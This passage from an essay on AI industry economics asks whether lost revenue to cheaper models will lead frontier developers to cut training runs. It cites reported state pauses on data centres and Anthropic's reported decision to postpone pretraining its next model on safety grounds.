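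The fourth step in the argument has no direct evidence yet, because no frontier developer is known to have reduced a training run after losing revenue to cheaper models. A reduction in 2027 or 2028 would be hard to attribute to lost revenue, because there are other possible causes. The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet* reports that current or incoming governors in nine American states have promised or imposed pauses on new data centres, holding up 41% of the country's planned capacity. Developers may also hold back by choice. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for safety. Less than two weeks later, Lotz reported that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, although it had more than $100 billion of new money to spend.
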